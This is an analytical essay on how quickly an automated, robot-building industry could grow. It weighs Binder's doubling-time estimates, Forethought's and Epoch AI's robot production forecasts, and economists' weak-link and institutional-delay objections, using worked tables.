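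Binder did the same for 402 American industries, using tables for 2017, the latest available. He found a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years when he included construction delays. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips made little difference, as in the invented economy. If half of output went to consumers, the doubling time was 20 months.

These speeds are for an economy that already consists of automated factories. If growth starts from today's economy, which mostly produces consumer goods and services, Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He measures physical output and does not forecast GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

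The calculation requires machines that do all the work in mining, manufacturing, construction and energy, so a complete set of narrow machines would give the same growth rate as general AI. Binder notes that it does not matter whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers. He assumes general AI because he thinks it would make all the necessary machines possible at once.

### How quickly robots could multiply

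Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will raise physical output before robots can do most manual work. In the first of its three stages, AI watches human workers through cameras, tells them what to do next and coordinates whole projects. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines copy themselves within days or weeks. The evidence for the third stage is that insects and rats breed quickly, which shows that small organisms can multiply fast but doesn't show how to build a machine that can.

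Forethought calls its figures rough. For the first stage, it multiplies three factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations, and 2 for office workers who switch to manual jobs. It rounds the product, 12, to about 10.

The factor of 3 comes from comparing the best firms with the average, and the nuclear sites of 1981 allow a rough check. Without delays or rework, their workers could have done in 11.16 hours what took them 40, which is 3.6 times as fast. A threefold gain is therefore conceivable on a very badly run site. But good firms are good partly because they have good workers and equipment, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. The last factor requires accountants to become pipefitters, which takes training as well as instructions through an earpiece. Without that factor, and with some overlap between the others, the gain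 would be perhaps three to five times.

That would still be a great deal, and it might not require general AI, because existing general-purpose models could supply some of the directions.

For the second stage, Forethought compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (clearly misprinted in the note as billions), so it would take about two years to produce output worth as much as its capital. Forethought thinks better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less, though elsewhere in the same note it gives "a few years". The lower estimate is close to Binder's, but the two are not fully independent, since Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the approach.

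In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) based their analysis on existing factories and parts. They left out robots that build robots and assumed that ordinary human managers and workers would run everything.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
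| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is a poor guide to the future, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine at best. It takes two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

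The scarcest components are precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million a year of one important type, and each humanoid needs six, so current output could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Like the vitamin parts of the lunar factory, these gearboxes are a small share of the robot, but a shortage of them can delay the whole machine.

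Denain and Rivière then supposed that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They thought factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years is higher, though he includes machines of all shapes and assumes that AI helps to build them. If a year's production of three million humanoids worked around the clock and each replaced three people, they would do the work of nine million people, well under 1% of the billions who do physical work.

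Human labour would not limit this early growth. Factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff, not counting workers at parts suppliers. People could build the first several million robots without general AI. More capable AI would matter because it would give customers a reason to buy the robots.

### Weak links

Economists who study automation mostly expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that cannot fully replace one another. A very large supply of steel does not make up for having no welders. In their formula, output is

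*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *Y*ᵢ is the amount of each task and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is below 1, unlimited amounts of most tasks still give only limited output.

If σ is ½, for example, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). If a task that accounts for 2% of costs becomes free, output rises by only 2%. But if 95% of the work becomes free, output rises 20-fold, even if nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Weak links therefore make the early gains from automation small and the late gains very large, so the gains depend heavily on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

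Jones and Tonetti estimate from historical data that if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075, a rate that doubles output in 28 years. In an extreme case, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model becomes explosive around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) likewise writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

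These forecasts rest on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines took over in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a heroic measurement. Their history also contains no period in which one technology could do most work. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) makes the related objection that automation would happen sooner than Jones assumes. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% annual growth by 2040, a doubling time of almost six years, whereas the post predicts at least 30%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

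Binder would answer that his calculation starts after the weak links in industry are gone. That makes it consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which full automation also leads to explosive growth. He disagrees with them about how long it takes to get there, which the input-output tables don't show.

They also estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth if it had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with its existing machines improving as they did. Nearly all the machines that took over new tasks were narrow, so narrow automation can change an economy profoundly, but it did so slowly, over 70 years.

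*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stall, from supplementary work, which an economy can grow without. In Restrepo's model, growing computing power eventually automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the rest. Fortune (2026) quoted his conclusion that much of today's work may never be automated because growth does not depend on it. If he is right, industry can keep expanding without automating many human jobs, but it would have to automate the electrician's, because every new factory needs wiring.

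### What if physical work stays expensive?

Restrepo assumes that computers can do any task at some finite cost. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, instead assumes that some essential physical tasks cannot be automated, so people keep doing them and earn a lasting share of income. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often harder for computers than mathematics is.

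A numerical example in the same paper assumes that physical work takes a very large but finite amount of computing, 10 million times as much as office work, and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. Office work becomes automatable after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and the 80-year gap follows from these two assumptions.

Bara cites estimates of the ratio that range from 100 to 10 million, and the example uses the highest. With a ratio of 100, physical work would follow 23 years after office work. Faster progress would also shorten the wait. Forethought estimates that computing per dollar doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI programs doubles every year or faster. At those rates together, the wait would be only about 16 years with a ratio of 10 million, and less than five with a ratio of 100.

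The stronger assumption, that some physical tasks can never be automated, is hard to defend for tasks a person can already do through a teleoperated machine, because the hardware is good enough and only automatic control is missing. The assumption is easier to defend for work that requires a better hand than any robot has, such as feeling a loose strand inside a connector. But that obstacle is mechanical and more computing does not help, so the model provides no estimate of how long the obstacle might last.

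### Whether institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raised a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. By this argument, the robots for a self-expanding industry may be ready long before firms, regulators, insurers and electricity companies are.

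Binder replies that such delays would postpone the explosion but not stop it. He argues that nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years hardly matter. He also thinks AI workers will spread faster than earlier inventions because firms can hire them much as they hire skilled staff. He expects factories to move to another state if their own bans the robots, and a country that refuses them to see a rival gain a far larger industry.

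To test the claim about delays, suppose every new machine in the invented steel-and-machine economy has to wait for a permit or a grid connection before it can start work.

| Extra wait for each new machine | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year |
| 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 2.2 years |
| 7 years | 3.3 years |

Even with a seven-year wait, like that for a grid connection in some American cities, the economy doubles every 3.3 years once its growth rate settles, so Binder is right to that extent. But the table assumes that the office issuing permits can handle twice as many applications whenever the economy doubles. If the office can approve only 100 machines a year, the economy has 1,100 machines after ten years instead of about 100,000, however capable the robots are. A fixed number of approvals makes growth linear instead of exponential, as does any institution that does not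 expand with the industry.

Existing general-purpose models could help such an office read more applications, but they could not persuade a community to accept ten times as many power lines, or New Mexico to accept the gas pipeline for Oracle's data centre.

Competition between places weakens such limits. In Memphis, xAI found a way to run turbines without permits, which supports Binder's view that a determined owner will find somewhere to build. But even with the government's support, the first reactor in the United Arab Emirates took about 12 years. An automated economy would need thousands of such projects, though many would be simpler than a reactor. Institutions could plausibly stretch Binder's one-year doubling time to several years. Whether they could hold it back for decades depends on how many governments choose to.

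### If people keep one task in twenty

Binder also answers the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people must still do one task in 20, he writes, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the people freed from the other tasks can do the remaining one. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

This is the 1/(1 − *s*) formula with *s* at 95%, and the arithmetic is correct if the one task in 20 takes 5% of the working time. Output also depends on how many people move to the remaining task, as in the invented firm that was short of electricians. Suppose 100 workers divide their time equally among 20 tasks, so that each task gets the work of five people, and machines take over 19 of the tasks.

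| Freed workers who move to the last task | People doing it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Unchanged |
| 10% | 14.5 | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 52.5 | 10.5 times |
| All | 100 | 20 times |

The move also has to be quick. An economy that doubles every year grows 20-fold in 4.3 years, while an electrical apprenticeship in the United States takes four to five years. If the last task is wiring, the number of electricians also has to double every year. But if each qualified electrician can train only one apprentice at a time, and training takes four years, the number of electricians, and therefore the output of the whole economy, doubles only every four years. Growing 20-fold then takes 17 years, even though machines do 95% of the work perfectly.

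AI could shorten an electrician's training, as in Forethought's first stage, by guiding a beginner through each connection. It could also divide the work so that a new recruit learns one kind of joint in a month and someone experienced checks the result. Both would help more if the remaining task were mainly manual than if it required judgement about unexpected faults.

The remaining task might also be checking the machines' work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce resource in an economy full of AI is people's capacity to verify its work and take responsibility for it. Three minutes of checking for every hour of work people used to do would be one-twentieth of the original labour. Retraining people to do this may be especially slow if, as Catalini and colleagues fear, automating junior jobs removes the experience that teaches people to check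 work well.

Binder's reply supports narrow automation as much as general AI, because the arithmetic is the same whether one general system or 19 separate machines take over 19 tasks. If narrow machines could do the work that fills 95% of the hours in industry, and the freed workers could do the rest, output could grow 20-fold without general AI. The case for general AI would then depend on what happens after that, or on how much sooner it would reach 95%.

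The main difficulty is the cost of setting up the machines. Suppose each of Binder's 402 industries involves 300 tasks, as in the hypothetical solar plant, and automating one task costs $2 million. Designing every machine once would cost $241 billion, less than a tenth of what American manufacturing produces in a year. If each industry has 1,000 sites and every site needs its own engineering, the total would be $241 trillion, which nobody could pay. General AI might reduce the cost to $50,000 per task at each site, if the hardware also became cheap. The total would then be $6 trillion, slightly more than the value of all the equipment and buildings in American manufacturing.

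A self-expanding industry has an unusual advantage here, because it can grow mostly by copying itself. If the thousandth factory is identical to the first, the machines designed for the first can do the same 300 tasks again. The lunar factory proposed in 1980 would have relied on this by building replicas from a fixed list of parts. Narrow automation is therefore better suited to copying a factory than to building a varied city.

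But copies do not stay identical for long. The next site has different soil, a supplier changes a motor, or a worn machine fails in a new way. In an economy that still employs people, a repair crew can handle these problems, and it can serve more factories as the machines become more reliable. If each factory needs 100 hours of such repairs a year, 1,000 factories need about 50 full-time workers and a million need 50,000. Operators on Earth could do many of the repairs on the Moon remotely, but the asteroid belt is too far away for that, so robots there would have to find and repair most unfamiliar faults themselves.
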